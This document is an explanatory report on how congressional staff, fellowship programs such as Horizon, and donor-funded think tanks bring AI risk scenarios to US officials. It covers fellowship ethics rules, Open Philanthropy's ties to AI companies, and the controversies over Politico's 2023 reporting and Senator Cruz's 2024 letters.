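# Who brings AI scenarios to American officials: staffers, fellowship programs and funded think tanks

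## How outside experts and outside money reach American officials

An AI scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence could develop and what would follow, such as a terrorist building a pathogen with a chatbot's help, an AI system escaping its developers' control, or China overtaking the United States in military AI. Members of Congress and senior officials have to decide whether to act on these scenarios, but few have the time or training to read the technical work behind them. They usually hear a version from someone else, such as an aide, a visiting specialist, a think tank researcher at a hearing, or a consultant with a government contract. These intermediaries, or brokers, pass on some scenarios and leave out others, so they can shape what officials worry about even if everything they pass on is accurate.

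Since 2023, journalists and senators have asked who pays the brokers. They charge that a small circle of donors with ties to AI companies financed much of the advice Washington received, and that this advice emphasized catastrophic risk (mass death or a lasting loss of human control) over present harms (the bias, privacy loss, fraud and faked images that existing systems produce). The donors and their grantees answer that they were filling a gap that Congress itself had created.

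### The shortage of technical staff

A member of Congress has personal staff, who answer only to that member and cover whatever the member has to vote on. Committee staff work for a committee's chair or its senior minority-party member, and they plan hearings, pick witnesses and draft bills on the committee's subject. An AI scenario that convinces a personal aide has reached one office, but committee staff can use the same scenario to plan a hearing and then draft part of a bill.

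Congressional staff are stretched. House offices lost 3,040 staff positions between 1979 and 2015 and the Senate lost 35, according to Brookings Institution figures in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, a 2018 review by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Technical knowledge is even scarcer. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026), Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said aides come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI."

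Congress once had its own office to advise it on technology. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often took expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend its money. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), counts about 750 reports, background papers and other products over the office's life. Members of Congress controlled its agenda. Its board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party. The office could begin a study only if a committee chair or the board requested it, or if the director chose to after consulting the board. Its reports set out the issues without recommending a specific policy.

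Critics called the studies by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) slow and costly, said some were biased, and argued that other agencies could do the same work. In 1995, during a wider drive to shrink government, Congress stopped funding the office, whose last full-year budget was $21.3 million, and it closed on September 29 of that year, according to the archive of its publications at Princeton University. Congress never repealed the law that established the OTA. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final spending act left the money out.

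The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has taken over part of OTA's work. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a science and technology team that has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. It is hard to know whether OTA would have steadied the AI debate had it survived, since critics called it slow even on technologies that developed far more slowly than AI. Congress did lose a taxpayer-funded source of technical advice whose subjects both parties chose together.

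Companies are one substitute. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $6 million. But lobbyists register and declare their clients. The harder cases involve people whom officials treat as neutral experts or as their own staff.

### Four channels, and who selects in each

Scenarios reach officials through staff, fellows, think tanks and commissioned reports.

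Congressional staff have the closest access to lawmakers, and the member or committee chair hires them. Fellows are specialists who spend a year or two in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank, usually paid by an outside organization. Think tanks, funded largely by grants, publish reports, brief officials privately and supply witnesses for hearings. Agencies also commission reports from outside firms, and these need not state the agency's view. The State Department commissioned one on catastrophic AI risk from Gladstone AI, a small company.

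Someone makes a choice at each step between the writing of a scenario and the passage of a law. First, fellowship programs choose applicants, donors choose research groups to support, and agencies choose firms for contracts. Chance can then affect where the experts are placed. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) profiles TechCongress, a nonprofit that has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices. In it, the technologist Victoria Houed says she hoped to work on consumer protection but landed in the office of the Speaker of the House, where she helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. Some fellows work directly for committees. TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2025) lists a former Google data scientist on the minority staff of the Senate's homeland security committee.

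The choices made after placement leave fewer traces. An adviser decides which scenario to put in a two-page memo. Committee staff decide who testifies, and with only three or four witnesses, adding an expert on engineered pandemics can mean dropping one on biased hiring software. Finally, someone's wording goes into a bill, an executive order or a regulation. Outsiders can usually reconstruct the witness list but seldom the memo, so arguments about influence rely heavily on money and job histories, which are at least recorded somewhere.

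### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the rules for fellows in Congress

In autumn 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the investigation that started much of the argument. It gave the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) as the legal basis for the fellowships, stating that the act lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in the federal government. The statute supports the claim about the federal government much better than the claim about Capitol Hill.

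The Act allows a federal agency to borrow an employee from a state or local government, a university or an "other organization". That last category includes federally funded research centers and nonprofits with a principal function of providing advice, research or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency head may extend it by two more. For this purpose, Title 5 of the U.S. Code defines "Federal agency" as executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. The list does not include the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch,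 though a senator's office does not seem similar to the bodies listed. Politico's sentence could be right about Capitol Hill only if OPM had made such an addition.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* requires a federal agency that borrows staff from a nonprofit to review the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, bylaws and tax status and certify that it qualifies. The person must already have worked for the nonprofit for at least 90 days in a career position, so a nonprofit cannot hire an AI specialist and immediately lend her to the Pentagon. All parties sign a written agreement, and the agency keeps a copy. After four continuous years, the person must return to the nonprofit for at least twelve months.

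The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) does not determine who ultimately pays an outside expert's salary. Benjamin Buchanan, an AI researcher at Georgetown University, joined the Biden White House under the IPA. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it every month, according to records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, and any donor influence would have come from funding the research center he came from. Buchanan told the newspaper that he complied with all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

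Each chamber of Congress has its own rules for fellows. The House bans "unofficial office accounts", and since 1977 it has interpreted that ban to cover donated labor as well as donated money. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowship programs that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. Members may select or approve their fellows, but an office must not give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, beyond broadening the fellow's knowledge. In the manual's example, a scientist on a drug company's payroll may serve on the science committee if she stays off legislation that would directly benefit the company. Enforcement is weak because fellows whom the House does not pay are not House employees, and the committee acknowledges that House rules technically cannot bind them. It advises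 offices to get a promise of good conduct.

Under Senate Rule 41 (*United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*), an outsider who works full time for the Senate for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. If someone serves more than four weeks on non-government pay, their supervisor must report who pays them and how much, at the start, every quarter and at the end. The Senate Ethics Committee (2021) lets the supervising senator judge whether a fellowship is mainly educational or mainly a way of getting the office's work done.

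| Arrangement | Governing rules | Usual paymaster | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside specialist in an executive agency | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Home employer, sometimes with federal reimbursement | Written agreement, held by the agency |
| Fellow in a House office or committee | House ethics rules | Outside sponsor | No filing with the House |
| Fellow in a Senate office or committee | Senate Rule 41 and ethics rules | Outside sponsor | Reports of the payer and the amount |
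| Federal employee on loan to a committee | Separate rules for detailees | Usually the home agency | In the Senate, a signed agreement to follow its code |

The Senate's disclosure records are often incomplete. POGO read 442 reports that the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018 and found that about 14 percent lacked the source of income and about as many lacked the amount. It also compared the files with the alumni directory of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which runs one of the largest fellowship programs. For 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, only 30 percent of the fellows had filed both required forms. Even a complete form may not show the original funder. If a foundation gives money to a nonprofit that pays the fellow, the form lists the nonprofit, and no rule requires anyone to name the foundation.

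In one conflict that POGO described in 2018, the American Nuclear Society paid $60,000 to a fellow who worked for the Senate's energy committee on a bill with nuclear provisions that the society supported. POGO, which itself places fellows in Congress, did not claim that the society had set out to manipulate the bill, but thought the case appeared to violate Senate rules. None of the conflicts it described involved AI.

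Those rules are hard to apply to AI fellowships. The Senate's guidance bars fellows from issues "related to the interest of the individual company or industry" that pays for them, which suits sponsors such as reactor builders or drug firms. A charitable foundation that wants the government to take catastrophic AI risk seriously has a policy goal but, if "interest" is read narrowly, nothing to gain. If the House's phrase "direct or indirect benefit" is read broadly, however, a fellow who drafts a bill that advances the foundation's mission is helping the foundation. Much of the dispute over AI fellows is about which reading to adopt.

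### Lobbying as free labor

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. This has long puzzled political scientists, because lobbyists trying to buy votes or change minds would go to the undecided. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) proposed that lobbyists mostly give their allies research, political intelligence and labor, so that those legislators can work harder for what they already want.

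In Hall and Deardorff's model, which comes from consumer theory, a legislator's office divides limited effort between one issue, here AI, and everything else. Suppose the office has 40 hours a week for policy work and spends four of them on AI. Ten donated hours of general help raise the total to 50. The model assumes that an office with more resources divides them in the same proportions, so AI gets five hours, only one more than before, and other subjects get 45. Under a matching grant, an outside specialist adds an hour for every hour the office itself spends on AI, so the total on AI doubles to eight before the office changes its plans. Each hour of AI work also now takes only half an hour of the office's own time, while other work takes as much as before. Hall and Deardorff show that progress on the favored issue must rise more under a matching grant than under a simple gift, while progress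 on other issues may go up or down.

They regard matching as the realistic case, because a lobbyist can get nothing done without the office's own staff and its member's standing. A full-time fellow could either increase or reduce the office's own work on AI. If the fellow needs supervision, meetings and the member's attention, the office becomes more involved in the subject. If the fellow takes it over, the aide who used to spend four hours on it moves to something else, and the fellow becomes the only person in the office who follows AI, leaving no one on its own staff to check what it hears.

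Hall and Deardorff did not study paid fellows, who are not lobbyists, but their theory yields predictions about them. Fellows should end up in offices that already care about their subject, and they should increase how much an office does more than they change what it wants. Sponsors should especially value committee leaders, who have more professional staff and more control over the agenda. Groups without voters or campaign money should still gain access, because their help is useful to the office. The prediction about placement matters most for judging the AI cases. If fellows go to offices that are already interested, then finding one in the office of a senator who is writing an AI bill is weak evidence that the fellow caused the bill. The fellow might still have made the bill come sooner or go into more detail on the fellow's specialty.

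Two of the theory's assumptions fit AI poorly. Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators can easily tell what an interest group wants, because groups testify and publish their positions. That is less safe when the money passes through an intermediary. They also assume that the legislator already has a view to subsidize. Hammond's callers, whose bosses want to do "something", don't have much of a view, so the choice of scenario may set their goal. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbying sometimes changes legislators' preferences, under conditions they consider relatively uncommon. Those conditions may have been fairly common for AI, a new technology that most members had barely thought about before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

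### Open Philanthropy and its ties to AI companies

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a funder in most of the cases. It draws most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Many of the movement's adherents rank catastrophic risk from AI among the most important problems. Open Philanthropy paid for the start of the Horizon fellowship, which places AI specialists in Congress and agencies, and has made large grants to the think tanks RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security.

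Open Philanthropy's ties to AI developers predate most of those grants. In 2016 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, led a $50 million investment in Asana. The next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the funder, told Politico that the money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares. Asana and OpenAI also shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

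The links to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, are closer. Moskovitz took part in its $124 million funding round in 2021. When Politico's article appeared, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board, though Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and its director of AI strategy at the time, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive.

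Moskovitz said he invested for the same reason he gave money away, "addressing safety and security issues around transformative AI coming to market", and he pledged to put any returns back into philanthropy. The Washington Examiner reports that in 2025 he transferred his Anthropic stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

The pledge and the transfer greatly weaken the crudest charge, that Moskovitz paid for advice to Congress to get richer. They do less to counter a subtler one, because a charity that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away if Anthropic prospers, and its staff may trust the company's view of the dangers because they know its founders well. The transfer also came after most of the disputed grants and placements of 2022 to 2024, so for those years critics had only the pledge to consider.

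It is unclear which policies would have served the investment. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller ones. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought licensing, which would require companies to get government permission to build or release such models, would do the opposite because only a few firms could comply. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in 2023, saying it "looks like picking winners". A financial motive would not easily explain his opposition, since Anthropic supposedly stood to gain from the policy. Even without a financial motive, the small number of people on both sides of the grants, many of them friends, colleagues or relatives, remains a concern.

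## Horizon fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks

Politico's 2023 investigation centered on the Horizon Fellowship, which trains specialists in AI and biotechnology, helps them find a host in Washington and pays their salaries while they work there. Open Philanthropy started the fellowship, and critics have argued ever since that a donor worried about AI catastrophe was placing sympathetic people close to lawmakers.

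### From a grantmaker's project to a separate institute

The fellowship grew out of a hiring problem. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had worked as a contractor at OpenAI for a few months, helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and recruited some of its staff. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that people who knew the technology well had no policy experience and were risky to hire, so it was easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted to send the technical candidates somewhere to learn policy but found few programs that would take them.

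Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to try out a fellowship and invited applications, with a deadline of September 15, 2021. It called the long-term effects of technologies such as AI and biotechnology one of its top priorities, and sought people with an interest or expertise in them who wanted to explore a career in U.S. policy. It set aside almost $3 million for the class that started work in 2022.

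Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Politico that Horizon's founders began as consultants to the funder, which "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows." Zwetsloot also says he ran the project independently. But Open Philanthropy published the 2021 invitation on its website under its own name. In it, Open Philanthropy promised applicants introductions to hiring managers, made any second term subject to its agreement, and said it would pay some fellows directly. The two men's statements are consistent with the invitation if the consultants did the work under their client's name, but the fellowship still had no legal existence apart from its funder when it chose its first class.

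Horizon became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has been tax-exempt since 2022, according to Charity Navigator. Zwetsloot said the plan had always been for Open Philanthropy to become one funder among several, and that Horizon had to raise money widely to last. The Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation were early supporters. When Politico asked what share of the budget still came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer.

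The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Good Ventures, another foundation run by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the gift could have covered more than four years at that rate. At the time of the Politico article, then, Horizon was managed independently but depended heavily on the same couple's money.

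It is harder to tell who has funded Horizon since. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $7.5 million in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, alongside much smaller gifts. Both organizations manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor recommends grants and the managing charity makes them, so the filings don't identify the original donors. Horizon says its donors span the ideological spectrum. Outsiders cannot tell whether the $10.9 million from these two sources came from new supporters or old ones.

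Horizon says it turns away donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. That rule would not exclude a donor like Open Philanthropy, whose stated aim was to get more people who cared about certain problems into government, regardless of their positions on particular bills.

### How fellows are chosen, trained and placed

Horizon looks for knowledge of a technology and does not require policy experience. It says its fellows have included engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors. Before they look for a post, fellows take about ten weeks of part-time remote training, with a weekend in Washington. The 2026 course covered how the federal government works, skills such as writing policy memos, and "AI and biosecurity policy debates", according to the notice that Opportunity Desk reposted.

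Those debates are where Horizon itself could most easily promote one AI scenario over another. Zwetsloot said it does not "impart policy positions" and that fellows hear from guest speakers with policy experience. But even without taking a position, Horizon has to choose which disputes the course covers. Checking for a tilt would require the reading lists and the speakers' names.

Horizon introduces fellows to possible hosts after their training, and most receive several offers. Zwetsloot said it does not direct them to particular congressional offices. In the original scheme, fellows drew up their own shortlists, and the program then contacted hiring managers, commented on writing samples and coached fellows for interviews. Anyone who found no host had to leave. Open Philanthropy expected few fellows to fail to find a host because offices badly wanted this kind of help. It noted that TechCongress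 had received seven placement offers for each fellow in 2020, and that 100 offices had sought 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2019.

With that many offers, fellows do much of the choosing. A specialist who came to Washington to work on AI will probably prefer a senator who is writing AI legislation. Fellows could therefore cluster around the main AI bills without Horizon or its donors steering them, so clustering would be poor evidence of a plan, even if it suited a donor.

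In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus a health insurance stipend, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. For the class starting in 2027, Horizon offers $78,000 to more than $190,000 and also accepts senior candidates.

Fifteen people made up the first class, and Open Philanthropy published their names, backgrounds and hosts. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity.

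| Type of host | Fellows in 2022 | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks | 10 | Brookings Institution (2), Carnegie Endowment (2), Center for Health Security (2), Center for Strategic and International Studies, CSET, Center for Democracy and Technology, Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Federal agencies | 3 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Department of Defense, Department of Health and Human Services |
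| Congress | 2 | Senator Martin Heinrich's office, Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science |

Horizon said in a 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and had another 35 in its 2026 class, its largest. In the second half of 2025, the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows who had gone to Republican congressional offices and six who had gone to Democratic ones.

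Horizon also reports that every fellow has found a host and that a large majority of alumni stay in policy or public service. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation that recommends the institute to donors, found that everyone who had finished by then had stayed, but said it was too early to judge the effect on careers. TechCongress reports that about two-thirds of its graduates move into public service and nonprofits. Horizon selects people who already want such work, so a high figure does not prove that the fellowship changed anyone's path. The donors' money can still affect government for much longer than a year or two, because some fellows move onto the public payroll and stay.

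### Politico's investigation

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for his AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other fellows worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for advanced AI, and for two committees with major influence over AI rules. Politico also found current and former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

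Politico asked the congressional offices what the fellows did.

| Office | What Politico reported | The office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (D) | AI fellow, photographed at the Senate's closed AI forum | The senator decides policy, and senior aides always supervise the fellow |
| Sen. Mike Rounds (R) | Fellow, photographed at the same forum | No response |
| Sen. Todd Young (R) | Biosecurity fellow | Limited involvement in AI, more work on a biotechnology commission |
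| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D) | AI fellow who came straight from OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing; the senator makes his own decisions |
| House Science Committee | AI fellow | Works under policy staff on innovation and competitiveness |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI fellow, since hired full time | Worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act |

Politico established where the fellows were placed and where the money came from, and nobody disputed either. Photographs showed two fellows at the September 2023 AI Insight Forum, a private meeting of senators, technology executives and researchers. That is better access than most outside experts get, but aides normally attend meetings, and their presence does not show what they told their senators.

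Politico went further and reported that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". It cited Open Philanthropy's description of the job, which included "drafting legislation". That wording comes from the 2021 invitation to applicants, published before any fellow had started work. It shows that the funder expected congressional fellows to help write bills, and it would be surprising if none had, but it does not show which bills they worked on or whether a fellow put a catastrophic scenario into one. The article includes no memo, draft or email by a Horizon fellow.

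The fellow in Senator Young's office doesn't fit the claim that the network was pushing "AI apocalypse" to the top of the agenda. Young's office said the fellow mainly helped with the senator's seat on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Young already held that seat, so the fellow was adding labor to work he had already chosen, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy predicts. Counting this placement as part of an AI takeover campaign makes Schumer's group of three look more uniform than it was. The placement does fit Open Philanthropy's other main concern, engineered pandemics, so the funder was still getting help on a risk it cared about.

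The Commerce Committee fellow fits the claim even less well, having worked mostly on industrial and science policy. The fellow spent most of the fellowship on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories and authorizes research, including some on AI. But the committee, one of the main ones for AI, then hired the fellow, so a specialist who got started with a donor's money became permanent staff there.

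The other fellows' work was just as varied, judging by the examples Zwetsloot gave the Chronicle. One had audited AI tools for equity, and another had studied technology infrastructure in Africa. A fellow at the health department helped run its program providing free home COVID tests and masks. Zwetsloot was choosing examples that would reflect well on Horizon, so they cannot show how much of the fellows' work concerned catastrophe.

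Influence is most plausible, but least documented, in Blumenthal's case. His office hosted a fellow who had just come from OpenAI while he was developing the kind of licensing plan that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly urged Congress to adopt. Blumenthal's spokesperson declined to say whether the fellow was involved in the plan. The senator hardly needed a fellow to hear Altman's argument, but a fellow could have worked out the details.

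### The 2022 document and the question of screening

Politico's strongest evidence about how fellows were selected was a Google document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. In it, Open Philanthropy welcomed applicants who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology, and said that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. When Politico looked, the passage about catastrophic risks was no longer on Horizon's page about the fellowship. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

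The document was consistent with how the program had begun, since the 2021 invitation asked for people interested in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biosecurity. A skeptic could have applied in good faith, because a person can be interested in a risk without believing it is likely. But applicants had to write a statement of motivation for a funder that had announced its priorities, and people who shared those priorities were probably more likely to apply. The pool may therefore have leaned toward people worried about catastrophe even if Horizon is right that it did not screen for belief.

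The first class of fellows had mixed backgrounds, which suggests that Open Philanthropy was not seeking only people worried about extreme risks. One fellow came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and others had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which are all concerned with distant or extreme dangers. But the class also included a researcher on algorithmic fairness, who joined a project on equity in civic technology, and a former consumer protection paralegal from the Federal Trade Commission. Another fellow had worked on AI bias at the Census Bureau and organized for Data for Black Lives, which helped convene a civil rights briefing on Capitol Hill in September 2023. Politico presented that briefing as a counterweight to Open Philanthropy's network.

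### Is a philanthropic salary a conflict of interest?

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, gave Politico the main ethical objection. He said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress", he said, calling it a conflict of interest. Levine rejected the idea that "pecuniary interests" motivated the funder or its grantees. Zwetsloot said the fellowship was not for pursuing policy goals.

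Stretton's remark about industry staff goes beyond the evidence. The fellows' pay came from a foundation, and although its main donor's stake in Anthropic was a reason for suspicion, it didn't make Horizon's fellows employees of an AI company. Some had worked in the industry, including the Blumenthal fellow and Heinrich's first fellow, a former engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia. Zwetsloot said that former employees of AI companies are sometimes quite critical of them because of what they saw there.

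His rule does not depend on that remark, though. A strict version would cover even a funder with a policy goal and no money at stake, so it would have ruled out the Senate AI placements.

The strict version would also end many other fellowships. Travis Moore told Roll Call that he modeled TechCongress on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows, which brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. The foundation has views about health policy, yet few people object when its fellows work on health. Congress could forbid these arrangements, but it would then have to pay for the expertise itself, which it has been unwilling to do. Zwetsloot told Politico that offices without their own experts are more likely to be "overpowered by corporate lobbying".

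David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the link to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI firms, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts through a supposedly independent foundation. The health fellows carry their sponsor's name, but constituents can't tell from the title "Horizon fellow" that the money comes from Moskovitz.

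Open Philanthropy was less secretive about the fellows than Skaggs suggested. It had announced the first class on its website, with each fellow's host, and Politico took some of the placements it reported from Horizon's site. Four days after Politico's story, Sage Lazzaro retold it in Fortune's AI newsletter and wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, a word Politico had not used. Her article, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), also repeated Politico's doubtful claim that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act covers fellows on Capitol Hill.

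Skaggs's remedy has become harder to apply since 2023. The early money came openly from Moskovitz and Tuna, but much of the 2024 money came through donor-advised funds, so a fellow who wanted to tell a senator exactly who was paying might not be able to find out.

The defenders' best argument is that the host controls a fellow's work. Horizon has no say in which bill a fellow drafts, and supervisors can reject whatever the fellow writes. This is a good answer to the fear that donors give orders, but a weaker one to concerns about advice, because supervisors without technical training may not notice which scenario a fellow left out of a memo. A reasonable rule would let fellows work on their subject but have the office name the original donors and check the fellows' advice against someone else's.

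### Senator Cruz's letters

In July 2024 Ted Cruz of Texas, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation (NSF) about AI staff they had borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. He asked the NSF to provide by July 15 a list of everyone working there under the Act or a similar program, with their duties and written agreements.

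President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave agencies more than 100 tasks. By April 2024 the White House reported that they had finished everything due within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people into AI roles. Cruz raised this in his letter to the NSF, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, and suggested that borrowed fellows might have done the work.

Cruz listed bringing in fellows as one of four ways the agencies could have coped, along with hiring, putting other work on hold, and giving current employees extra duties. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, replaced the other three with an ellipsis, so that agencies "would have had to . . . bring on AI fellows". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) quoted the shortened version. A reader of either would think Cruz had shown that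 the agencies could not have managed without fellows.

Cruz relied on newspapers for his claim that donors shaped policy. He cited Politico's 2023 article for the critics' concerns and a 2022 Politico report that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had funded staff in the White House science office. He cited a New York Post article for the claim that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. He concluded from these reports that "large AI technology companies" were influencing the administration from the inside. Schmidt and Moskovitz are rich men with large technology investments, but the letter contains no example of a company paying a salary under the Act.

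Deborah Raji and other critics in Politico feared that the fellows would distract lawmakers from bias and privacy. Cruz instead objected to AI regulation in general and dismissed "algorithmic discrimination", one of the harms Raji wanted addressed, as an "alarmist phrase". The same fellowships are unlikely to have both ignored present harms and overregulated them, although different fellows might have done one or the other.

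Cruz's claims about record keeping were better supported. The Government Accountability Office had told Congress in 2022 that the Office of Personnel Management lacked complete and accurate data and did not know how often agencies used the program, so neither Cruz nor the administration could have produced a government-wide count of borrowed AI staff. But Cruz also called the program a way to get talent "at no cost". A page later, he noted that the NSF had asked for money to help support 1,630 such positions, which meant taxpayers were paying part of the cost at that agency at least.

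Axios predicted a lengthy investigation if Republicans won the Senate, which they did. The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in April 2026 and mentioned the letters, but reported no replies from the agencies. Cruz's office did not respond to its questions. Founders Pledge quotes Cruz's remark that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI as a reason to fund Horizon.

### Export controls and the GAIN AI Act

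The Washington Examiner's earlier article on Horizon came closer than Politico's to connecting fellows with a policy. It used Horizon's published profiles of its fellows. One fellow worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee on "supporting export controls". Another, a data scientist, went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs those controls, and researched how the controls could "mitigate converged AI and bio risks". Both received offers to continue in government.

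Export controls limit sales of advanced chips to China, and many effective altruists support them. The second profile is the most relevant here because it shows a Horizon fellow bringing a catastrophic scenario, the combination of AI and biological weapons, into an agency's work. It does not show that the research changed a rule.

The Examiner's other example was a bill from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had a Horizon fellow in his office. During the fellowship, his staff worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters questioning Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers of top chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defense bill. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write the act.

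Horizon replied that it does not take or advance policy positions and that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". The claim about the host is believable in this case because, as the Examiner acknowledged, national security hawks also favor export controls, and a Republican senator could distrust China without an effective altruist's influence. To show that the fellow changed the bill, someone would have to find drafts from before and after the fellow arrived.

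It is also unclear which AI scenario the bill was meant to address. The military race with China could have been reason enough for it, without any mention of AI escaping human control, and that argument already had plenty of support in Congress.

### Skeptics among the fellows

Some fellows have publicly argued against the views that critics attribute to the program. The Examiner reported that fellows had published essays criticizing effective altruists' apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing overly burdensome regulation, but it did not name the essays or their writers. An unnamed source close to Horizon, who had socialized with fellows, said their views on effective altruism and export controls varied widely. This is thin evidence about how common the skeptics are, but it does rule out the idea that Horizon admits only believers. The Examiner was trying to document effective altruist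 influence, so it had little reason to invent these accounts.

Nobody has published a survey of fellows' opinions or a count of the policy positions they took at work. Either would be more informative than a list of placements. A group of fellows with mixed views could still skew the advice Congress receives if those who worry about catastrophe go to the offices writing AI bills while the skeptics go to think tanks.

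Horizon also pays people at an earlier stage through its Career Accelerator, launched in 2025, which offers remote training and grants of up to $100,000 to people seeking work in AI policy. The first two groups had more than 60 participants and received about $400,000 in grants, and Horizon plans to give out more than $1 million a year. The Senate's reports on fellows' outside pay would probably not include a grant that someone used to prepare for a government job with a normal salary, because that person is not a fellow on outside pay.

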